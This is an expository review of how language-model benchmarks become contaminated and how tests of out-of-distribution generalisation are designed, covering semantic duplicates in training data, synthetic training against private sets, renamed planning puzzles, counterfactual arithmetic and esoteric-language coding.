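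If a model's developers publish all its training data, anyone can trace its answers back to that data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds verbatim matches between a response from one of the Allen Institute's OLMo models and all of that model's training data, including the post-training data. Because the tool matches exact text, it can miss a source that the response rewords. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a trial on code with renamed variables and functions. The renaming broke longer passages into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

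For closed models, researchers often resort to *membership inference*, which uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. One common score, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens, on the theory that these should be higher if the model was trained on the text. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, tested such scores on 429 statements and minutes from the committee that sets US interest rates. They used models with known cutoff dates and searched the training data of OLMo 2 to count exact passages from the documents. The scores mostly reflected a document's period and type. Among documents of the same type and year, Min-K% did not separate those in the training data from those the search did not find. A low score therefore can't establish that a test item is outside a model's training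 data.

### Semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched open training data by meaning. They define a *semantic duplicate* as a training item with the same logical structure or algorithm as a test item but different wording, so that learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They call training on such items *soft contamination*. In their example, a task from MBPP, a benchmark of beginners' Python exercises, is to flatten a list that contains other lists, and a training document does this with different code.

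The definition covers training items that are more general than the test item, so a worked lesson on base-7 multiplication counts as a duplicate of every base-7 problem in a test. This standard suits a claim that a model can work out a method nobody taught it. It is too strict for a claim that a model can apply a method it was taught, because pupils who pass exams have had such lessons too.

The team searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data and all of the data for its three later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. From each of these five datasets, they took the 0.1% of texts with the highest cosine similarity to each programming problem. Gemini 3 Flash checked either the closest 100 or a random 100 of these texts for semantic duplicates, and a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs Flash flagged. All the MBPP problems had at least one semantic duplicate,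 as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. Checking only the closest match would have given 28.4% for CodeForces, so a shallow search can greatly understate how many test items have duplicates in the training data.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, since they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the first judge missed some duplicates. It missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which people had labelled the test problem as a special case of the training problem. False alarms push the figures up, because one flagged duplicate is enough for a problem to count as contaminated. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, a problem with 100 unrelated matches would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. The first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in the hand-labelled sample. The recheck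 should have removed many of these errors, but under its instructions, which were looser than the definition of a duplicate, a training problem also counted if it gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem. The MBPP result holds despite these errors, since about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain, because the search found only a few duplicates per problem.

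Standard decontamination removed very few of the duplicates:

| Method | Removed for CodeForces | Removed for MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared strings of 50 characters, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared runs of 13 tokens, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

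The Olmo team had already filtered the data, so the duplicates that were easiest to catch were less likely to be left. The same methods would probably remove a larger share of the duplicates in unfiltered text. The table still shows that a developer can follow normal practice and leave thousands of close equivalents in the data.

Filtering can also fail in simpler ways. The search found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team had reported scores on this benchmark and has since corrected the mistake. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase.

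### How much duplicates raise a score

Finding duplicates of test items in the training data doesn't show that they improve a model's score. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the "seen" items) and tested it on both halves. The exact duplicates were the original items, and the semantic duplicates were new versions that the team generated. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for Olmo 3 to learn from.

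The MuSR items were 250 murder mysteries in which the model had to choose between two suspects. A program generates each story from a tree of facts, so the team could write a new story from the same tree or change branches that don't affect the solution. For ZebraLogic, the team paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced one category with another, such as colours with shapes. They also used a control benchmark from a related area to check whether any gain carried over to it.

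| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0% | TrueDetective: 28.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing | – | 36.9% | ARC-Challenge: 50.1% |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Semantic duplicates (four kinds) | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
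| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4% | HumanEval: 55.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the gain of about 20 points was the same for mysteries the model had trained on and ones it hadn't, so it can't have come from remembering solutions. The model had learned how to solve this kind of mystery, or at least how these generated stories reveal the murderer. Fine-tuning on texts that were close to the MuSR items in the embedding search but weren't duplicates changed the score very little, so familiarity with the topic wasn't enough to produce the gain.

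The other benchmarks gave weaker results. Semantic duplicates did not help on ZebraLogic, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by almost nine points. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic, including many supposedly unseen items.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the overall pattern *shallow generalisation*, meaning a gain that reaches unseen items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. The evidence that the gain does not reach related benchmarks is weak. On TrueDetective, Olmo 3 scored 28% where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC, has little in common with logic puzzles. The best-matched control was HumanEval, which, like MBPP, consists of short Python problems. The semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points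 and the score on the unseen half of MBPP by 7, so the gain was not shallow in the one comparison with a suitable control. The 7-point gain is only about one and a half standard errors if the two scores are independent. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their controls are imperfect and recommend choosing ones on which the model scores well above chance.

They also tested a more realistic dose. If 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts are duplicates, then about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. The team took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, each model was compared with a copy that had trained on the clean examples:

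- Olmo 3 7B scored 11.4 points higher on the unseen mysteries;
- Qwen3 8B scored 9.9 points higher;
- Qwen3.5 9B scored 11.4 points higher.

All three differences were statistically significant, but the Olmo result is fragile. There was no difference halfway through training, and part of the final gap arose because the clean model fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, about what guessing between two suspects would give. Duplicates of all 125 mysteries also made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, a share that is realistic only for a benchmark as simple as MBPP. Natural duplicates of CodeForces problems are far rarer, and the team found none for MuSR.

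Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that soft contamination confounds benchmark gains, but they warn that this does not prove the gains are illusory. The MuSR result matters most for a dispute about generalisation, because it means that randomly withholding half of a benchmark does not create a test of anything beyond that benchmark.

### How dense training can defeat a private set

A private test set is in much the same position as the unseen half of MuSR if its items come from the same source as the public ones. Without seeing the private items, a developer can study the public examples, generate huge numbers of similar tasks, and train on those.

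Suppose that every puzzle in a benchmark applies three operations in order, chosen from a list of 40 that includes "rotate" and "fill the enclosed area". If each sequence of three operations is a rule, there are 40³ = 64,000 possible rules. A developer who generates a million random puzzles will cover each rule about 16 times on average, and the chance of missing any particular rule is less than one in a million. A model trained on these puzzles will have seen examples of practically every rule in the private set, even though a search of its training data for copies of the private puzzles would find none.

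The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) outlines how a developer could train a model on new tasks in the style of a benchmark. The model generates the tasks and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of tasks. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the developers intended it. In 2024 Chollet described this kind of training as cheating.

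The Foundation's main published evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as digits, and the Foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the model still wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6)" while solving a task. ARC assigns these colours to 3 and 6. Two different colours picked at random from ARC's ten would match both digits one time in 90, so the model had almost certainly learned the colour code from ARC material.

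This is good evidence of exposure to ARC but weak evidence of dense training. The public tasks have been on GitHub since 2019, and a model could have learned the colour code from a few web pages. The line also doesn't show that knowing the code improved any answer, and Chollet and colleagues concede that they can't measure the size of the effect. The evidence that synthetic tasks can help on a private set is clearer. NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition, relied heavily on them and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks, though it also trained on each task as it came up.

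An outsider could assign the digits to colours differently and see whether a model's score falls. A fall would show that the model depends on the familiar code, but an unchanged score would not show that the test items are outside the training data, because synthetic training data can easily include reassigned colours.

The Foundation addresses this by making the private set differ from the public one. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, and its private games use a wider range of mechanics than the public ones, with little overlap. It has 25 public games and 110 private ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. In the example with 40 operations, if the private puzzles also used 10 operations that appear in no public puzzle, about 49% of the private rules would contain at least one operation that the developer's generator lacks.

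But an item that differs from the public examples may still resemble the training data. A mechanic that is missing from the 25 public games may be common in commercial ones, so the Foundation also tries to avoid similarities with existing games. It deliberately made the private environments harder too, so a lower score on them could reflect difficulty, novelty or both. Outsiders also have to rely on the Foundation's account of how different these environments are.

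Spiesberger and colleagues suggest continually refreshing benchmarks or drawing random items from a growing pool. Either method helps only if the new items include new kinds of problems, because dense training already prepares a model for fresh items from an unchanged generator.

### Items written after the training cutoff

Without seeing a model's training data, researchers can rule out exact copies by using test items written after the model's *cutoff*, the date at which its training data end. Unsolved mathematical problems have a similar advantage, as nobody has written down their solutions. Items written after the cutoff may still be semantic duplicates of items in the training data. For example, a programming contest held after the cutoff may include a problem that contestants have been solving in other forms for decades.

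The stated cutoff may also be wrong. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, the central-bank documents in OLMo 2's training data end on 2 November 2022, a year before the cutoff on the model's information page. This error doesn't affect a test on later items, but it undermines a comparison of scores before and after the stated date, because some of the "before" items are also new to the model. Later fine-tuning can cause the opposite error by adding text from after the stated date.

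Researchers often compare scores on old and new items because a sharp fall at the training cutoff suggests that a model remembered the older answers. But it is hard to know what a model would score without memory. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only the date of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2%. They measured AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen high-growth quarter above a randomly chosen low-growth one. Guessing gives 0.5, but models that could not have seen most of the answers scored up to 0.64, apparently because their general assumptions about dates happened to match periods of strong growth. On a similar question about interest rates, models restricted to text from before each decision scored 0.79.

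Arunkumar and colleagues compared seven modern models with small ones that could not know the answers, using the same questions. Assuming that a model without memory would score 0.5 would have led them to find memory where there was none. Six of the seven did better than the small models on the growth question, which is sound evidence that they remembered something. The comparison requires models whose training data stop at a known date.

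### Models trained only on old text

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents one such model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It also presents a "modern twin" with the same design, trained on web pages. Because the pre-1931 model's training text predates digital computers, testing whether it can learn to program from a few examples is an unusually clean test.

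The team gave talkie and other models, both vintage and modern, Python problems from HumanEval, with some sample functions in the prompt. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with scale. All the vintage models' correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. With 100 attempts, however, a model that copied the example with small variations might also make the right change by chance.

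Later text is hard to keep out of the training data because old books come with modern introductions and footnotes, and some documents carry the wrong date. Levine and colleagues report that talkie contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the division of Germany. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from the books for their own model, TypewriterLM, but still doubt that anyone can eliminate such leaks completely. A footnote about Roosevelt would invalidate a test of forecasting but would hardly teach a model Python, so the harm from a leak depends on what the test is meant to show.

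Test items can also enter the training data through fine-tuning. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) formally counts a text as seen if it was used in either pretraining or instruction tuning, and requires both to respect the cutoff. Talkie's conversational version does not fully meet this condition, because Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to rate its answers and to chat with it. An earlier version wrote in bulleted lists after this process. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting only answers made up of words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus a few function words such as "the".

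The greatest limitation is that these models are weak. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, talkie scored 55.8% and TypewriterLM 43.3%, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3 4B, a modern model with less than a third of talkie's parameters. Poor scans account for part of the gap. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on machine-transcribed books was only 30% as efficient as training on versions that people had typed out, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A vintage model may therefore fail a test because of its size or its data. A success would be far more informative, but it would show what this kind of training can achieve, not how a particular commercial model gets its answers. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues planned to release a much larger model that summer, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed talkie among the largest of its kind.

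### Checking that test items differ from one another

If a test contains 100 versions of the same puzzle, a model that has met one of them in training may pass them all. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore checks pairs of ARC-AGI-3 environments by comparing the lengths of the programs that solve them. Let L(A) and L(B) be the lengths of separate programs for environments A and B, and L(A, B) the length of one program that solves both. The Foundation considers the pair too similar if

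L(A, B) ≤ ½ [L(A) + L(B)]

The idea is close to Chollet's use of program length to measure generalisation difficulty, but it works with programs that someone has actually written.

The threshold is lenient. Suppose each environment needs 200 lines and the two solutions can share 150 of them. The combined program has 250 lines, which is 37.5% shorter than 400, so the pair passes even though three quarters of one solution carries over to the other. Two solutions of equal length fail only if the combined program is no longer than either one alone. The check also doesn't detect when a large environment contains a small one. If A needs 100 lines and B needs at least 300, the combined program can be at most 25% shorter than the total, so the pair passes even if solving B includes solving A.

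Designers could catch more of these cases by measuring the saving against the shorter program, as a fraction:

[L(A) + L(B) − L(A, B)] / min(L(A), L(B))

This gives 0.75 for the environments with 150 shared lines and 1 for the small environment inside the large one. The result of either formula depends on how well the programmers wrote the solutions and on what their programming language already provides. Neither formula compares the environments with a model's training data, so a hundred environments can differ completely from one another and still all resemble games in that data.

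### Why test sets wear out

Even a secret test set loses value each time developers learn a score from it. Suppose a team tries 100 versions of a system on the same 120 private items, the size of ARC-AGI-2's private set, and each version has a true accuracy of 50%. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 4.6 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best version will score about 61% on average, and the team will naturally report that one. It would still average only 50% on new items. The team has in effect trained on the 120 items by choosing the version that suits them best, even though no item has leaked.

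The 2025 ARC competition drew 15,154 entries, so its organisers used one set of 120 tasks for the running leaderboard and another for the final ranking. This protects the final scores from selection during the contest, but it offers less protection over several years because winners have to publish their code. The organisers kept the ARC-AGI-2 competition open for 2026, so new teams can start from the methods that did best on the same private tasks.

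Testing a commercial model also means sending the items to the company's servers. Chollet and colleagues accept that this creates some risk of leakage, and use a separate "semi-private" set for these tests. Published items become unreliable fastest, because people discuss them, post solutions and write similar exercises, all of which can end up in the next model's training data.

A designer can slow a test set's loss of value through repeated use by limiting the number of runs, publishing how many have taken place and keeping several unused sets in reserve. To check whether a set has already lost its value, the designer can test the same system on a new set of equal difficulty from the same source. With 120 items in each set and scores near 50%, the gap would have to be at least about 13 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. This comparison can't detect dense synthetic training,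 because it raises scores on both sets equally.

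## Choosing how the test should differ from training

The items in a secret test set can still be just like the training data. To test out-of-distribution generalisation, a designer also has to choose how the test data will differ from the training data. This choice of distribution shift determines what a good score can prove. Sceptics also have a different easy explanation for success on each kind of shift.

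### New combinations and greater length

The best-known test of new combinations is SCAN, a set of 20,910 movement commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built it to see whether neural networks combine words as people do. For example, a person who learns a new verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice". For the typical SCAN command "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the correct output is LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The commands use only 13 words and the outputs only six actions, so the difficulty lies in combining them.

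Lake and Baroni trained small recurrent networks, then the standard design for machine translation, on part of SCAN and tested them on the rest. The results depended enormously on which part they held back:

| Held back from training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions (training went up to 22) | 20.8% |
| All combinations of "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
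| All combinations of "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The random split is an easy in-distribution test. One network reached about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands. In the length split, the training commands contained every word and construction that the test needed, but the networks still did poorly, partly because they ended their outputs too early. When the experimenters forced the output to the right length, the best network's score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

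In both the "turn left" and "jump" tests, the network learned a command on its own and then had to combine it with others, but the outputs were not equally new. The networks had seen the action LTURN in many contexts, because it also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", while JUMP occurred only in the answer to "jump". A designer who checked only the commands would have missed this difference.

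The training data may also not determine the correct answers to the "jump" test. Lake and Baroni concede that the networks could lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. The researchers therefore added some combined commands with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3% with eight added commands and 88.4% with 32. The networks generalised, but they seemed to need far more examples than a person would.

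A model can score highly and still make odd errors. One network that did well on "turn left" commands answered "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". A system that followed the rule would be unlikely to get the harder command right and the easier one wrong, so it is worth checking which commands a model fails on as well as how many.

*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that later SCAN splits, which only rearranged familiar words, led to the same conclusion as the original ones. It also reports that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

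SCAN is a poor test for current language models because its commands and answers have been on GitHub for years, and "jump" is not a new word to a model trained on the internet. Least-to-most prompting, in which a model solves a command piece by piece, later came close to a perfect score on the length split. A designer can run the same kind of test by defining an invented verb in the prompt and testing the model on combinations that include it. Success would show that the model can put a new meaning into familiar constructions. A sceptic could reply that learning a word from a definition is also a familiar task, because the internet is full of definitions followed by examples.

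Longer problems usually need longer answers, so a model may fail a test of length only because it reaches its output limit. This was one of the issues in a dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

### Prompts that already break a rule

Longer or recombined test items still obey all the rules of the training data. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) instead used prompts that already broke one of the rules. In their simplest case, they trained small networks on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, which follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and every a comes before every b. No continuation of the prompt "bbaab" can satisfy the second rule, but adding one more a would satisfy the first.

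No training string starts with "bbaab", so the prompt is outside the support of the training data. The training distribution doesn't determine a correct next token here, because the probability of a next token given the prompt is p(prompt and token) / p(prompt), which is 0/0.

Mészáros and colleagues therefore needed some other reason to call a continuation rational. They imagine an ideal learner that considers every program that could have produced the training data and gives each a weight proportional to

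2^(−K) × p(training data)

where K is the program's length in bits and the second factor is the probability that the program gives to the training data. The learner then averages the programs' predictions. If two programs fit the data equally well and one is 10 bits shorter, it gets about 1,000 times the weight. Nobody can actually compute this average, but it explains why a simple rule might survive when another rule breaks.

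The transformer balanced the a's and b's after 66% of such prompts. Three other architectures did so after 30% to 44% of them, and random output would do so 15% of the time. The transformer also did best when the strings had equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, but its success rate was only 19%, compared with 0.3% for random output.

In another language, b's come first and the number of a's is even. The transformer kept the number of a's even after only 7% of the rule-breaking prompts, where random output would score 50%. But it did so after only 16% of ordinary prompts, so it had never learned the language properly. We can learn little about generalisation from an OOD score unless the model first passes the in-distribution version of the test.

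In a small pilot study, people also found these tasks hard, and the transformer balanced the letters more often than they did. Failure is therefore not evidence that a model generalises worse than people. If a network succeeds, that suggests it learned two rules as separate parts, although it could also be that counting letters happens to suit transformers. The mixed results across the six languages partly support this alternative explanation. The design also works only with small models whose training data the experimenter controls, because strings like "bbaab" are not unusual on the internet.

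### The same puzzle under new names

For large models, a more practical design keeps the puzzle and changes its vocabulary. Kambhampati's group did this with Blocksworld, the block-rearranging problem in eggsyntax's forecasts. Suppose block A is on block B and the goal is to have B on A. In the original version, the plan is to unstack A from B, put down A, pick up B, and stack B on A. In "Mystery Blocksworld", the same plan is to feast A from B, succumb A, attack B, and overcome B from A. Another version replaces the words with random strings. In every version, the prompt includes rules for when each action is possible and what it changes, so a solver that used only these rules would do equally well on all of them.

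Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks, giving it one solved example. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested o1-preview without an example:

| Version | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 34.3% | 97.8% |
| Misleading words | 4.3% | 52.8% |
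| Random strings | 2.0% | 37.3% |

A later version of *PlanBench* (2022), the group's benchmark paper, concluded from the steep drop in GPT-4's performance that the model's success on ordinary Blocksworld was more likely due to pattern matching than to reasoning.

Eggsyntax objected in a footnote to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* that the disguise conflicts with ordinary English. In the disguised version, one object can "feast" another, and "pain object" is a fact. Someone who knows English well has to ignore what these words normally mean, which may be especially hard for a model because English is the language it handles best.

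GPT-4 did no better with random strings, which have no misleading meaning, so the clash with English cannot be the whole explanation. But as eggsyntax also pointed out, a person would find a prompt full of names like "aqcjuuehivl8auwt" nearly incomprehensible, and a solver has to copy each of them without error. Short invented words that fit English grammar, such as "dax", would avoid misleading meanings and be easier to read and copy.

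In another experiment, whose result is harder to explain away, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the key for translating Mystery Blocksworld back into ordinary Blocksworld. A model that could translate the problem and then solve it should have scored around 34%, but GPT-4 scored only 10%.

The difference between o1-preview's scores is harder to interpret, because the version with random strings also replaced the English sentences with PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Without an example, GPT-4 solved 210 of the ordinary problems in English but only 106 in PDDL. The change of format, rather than the names, may therefore explain some of o1-preview's fall from 52.8% to 37.3%.

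Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, ran a better-controlled test. They took 40 Blocksworld problems in PDDL and replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the names with meaningless ones, otherwise leaving the problems and their shortest solutions the same. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, solved 27 of the 40 with the original names and 16 with all of them replaced. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the vocabulary being harder for the model to interpret, but a plan also failed if the model miscopied a meaningless name, so copying errors may explain some of the drop.

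Newer models depend much less on names. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from a planning competition, some with hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools:

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
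| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition-winning planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as good with random names as a specialised planning program limited to 30 minutes per task. But it used more reasoning on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so the token limit may explain part of the remaining gap.

There is no sign that the model needed to recognise the puzzles to solve them with random names, although its written reasoning shows that it often recognised them and translated them back. It consistently identified four domains from their structure alone, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, but never identified the other four. If its success had depended on recognition, random names should have hurt more in the domains it failed to recognise. Instead, it solved seven fewer tasks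 in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. Small differences mean little here, since Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld tasks with random names (39) than with ordinary ones (35).

These results are strong evidence that the best models can plan from stated rules without help from familiar words. They don't show that a model can cope with a new kind of planning problem, because the new tasks come from public domains and follow the same statistical pattern as the competition's tasks. A model that copes with one shift may also still fail on another. On ordinary Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, o1-preview scored only 23.6%, much less than on short problems with random names.

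### A familiar task with a changed rule

Renaming changes only the solution's vocabulary, but a *counterfactual task* changes the solution itself by altering a rule that people usually take for granted. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. Wu and colleagues tested models on arithmetic in unusual bases, altered guitar tunings, a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped. Across 11 tasks, the models generally had some success with the changed rules but did consistently worse than with the usual ones.

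A test like this needs two controls. One is the same set of problems under the usual rule, because a model that makes mistakes in ordinary addition will make them in base 9 too. The other is a check that the model has understood the change. Wu and colleagues checked this with simple questions, such as which number comes next in the given base. A model that counts correctly in base 9 but gives the base-10 sum has presumably understood the instruction and still applied the usual rule.

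A model that adds correctly in base 9 may have only converted the problem into base 10. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, it could convert them to 25 (2 × 9 + 7) and 56 (6 × 9 + 2), add these to get 81, and convert the result back to base 9, where it is written 100. This requires only ordinary addition and a textbook method for converting between bases. Success would still show that the model can combine two skills correctly, which GPT-4 could not do with the Blocksworld key, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can add in base 9 directly.

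A designer can make conversion harder by choosing a rule with no standard recipe, such as having carries skip a column. In 27 + 45, the units make 12, so one writes 2 and carries 1 into the hundreds. The tens make 6, and the answer is 162. Anyone who can follow instructions can do such sums, but hardly anyone will have practised them. The designer should use several such rules, because any single rule might happen to be easy for a model or resemble something in its training data.

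Current models are much better at such tasks than GPT-4 was, but Liu and colleagues found that they still have difficulty with multiplication in base 7. To measure how much of that difficulty comes from the base, one has to compare multiplication in base 7 with multiplication in base 10, not with ordinary addition.

Success on counterfactual tasks supports the claim that a model can apply a stated rule even when a different rule is far more common in its training data. Because the prompt states the rule, success does not show that the model could have discovered it.

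### A familiar problem in a rare language

Another way to make the form of an answer unfamiliar is to require an obscure programming language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) asked models to solve 80 standard programming problems in five esoteric languages, designed as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that mostly move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. One of the easiest problems is to read two integers and print their sum. This takes a line or two in Python, but a Brainfuck program has to read the digits as separate characters, build the numbers from them and handle minus signs.

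Sharma and Chopra cannot see the training data of commercial models, so they argue indirectly that the languages are out of distribution. They counted GitHub repositories tagged with each language and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace and 11 for Shakespeare. They also argue that companies have no commercial reason to train models on these languages. This evidence makes large amounts of training material unlikely, but a model could still learn a good deal about Brainfuck from 2,028 repositories.

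GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 of the benchmark's problems in both Python and JavaScript, so the problems themselves were not too hard for them. In the esoteric languages, the highest score by any of the five models was 11.2%, and none solved a problem above the easiest of the four levels. Showing the models three solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points.

Giving a model tools changed the picture completely. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six coding agents the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could keep files from one problem to the next, run programs as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4's scores under different conditions were:

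| Condition | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no example | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Up to five rounds of error messages | 0% | 2.5% | 11.2% | 6.2% |
| Coding agent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |

On Whitespace, the same model went from solving no problems to solving all of them, so the original zero showed only that GPT-5.4 could not write the language unaided, not that it could not learn it. "With tools" is also an imprecise condition. The *EsoLang-Bench* project page lists a Brainfuck score of 13.8% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while GPT-5.4 running in Codex scored 98.8% in the later study.

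In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, a language whose code is laid out on a two-dimensional grid, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it by hand. When asked to add two numbers in Brainfuck, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of working Brainfuck. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus. According to their project page, the ban barely affected results in Whitespace and Shakespeare.

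The agents arguably succeeded on Brainfuck by turning an OOD task back into Python. Finding a way to reduce an unfamiliar problem to a familiar one is a useful kind of generalisation, and the prompt did not suggest the method, though the agents may have known the idea from published tools that translate ordinary code into Brainfuck. Even with the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems, about six times its best score without an agent's tools.

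Written advice to use Python to generate Brainfuck code did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 12 problems with or without the advice. It solved 64 when given a small library of Python functions for generating code. The library contained no solutions to the test problems, but it included much of what the stronger agents had built for themselves, so the higher score is not due to Sonnet alone.

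The design does not separate the effects of rarity and difficulty. Sharma and Chopra say that these languages are hard by design, and a good programmer who had never seen Brainfuck would also struggle. All six agents did better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, even though Whitespace has about a sixteenth as many repositories, which suggests that rarity was not the main obstacle. A cleaner test would use a newly invented language that is as convenient as Python but has different keywords and grammar. A fall in scores would then be due mainly to unfamiliarity.

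### Invented worlds with hidden rules

In the planning, counterfactual and programming tests, the model gets the rules from the prompt or the documentation. Chollet demands adaptation to truly new tasks, so a test of his criterion should make the model discover the rules itself. Eggsyntax ran a project like this to find out whether language models could do science in invented toy domains. In a later review of *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax wrote that the models could work out such domains "up to some level of complexity, and not that reliably". Eggsyntax had not yet published the full results, and without scores or a comparison with people this is only weak evidence for the proponents.

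In a simple version, a program might label sets of three numbers as "glorp" or "not glorp" by a hidden rule, for example that the largest number is the sum of the other two. The model proposes sets and sees their labels. It learns that 2, 3, 5 is glorp, that 2, 3, 6 is not, and that 5, 2, 3 is, so the order doesn't matter. After a fixed number of experiments, it has to label 20 new sets. Half of these should be glorp. Very few random sets would be, so a model could otherwise score well by always answering "not glorp". Even a model that knew exactly half were glorp would guess all 20 correctly less than once in 100,000 attempts.

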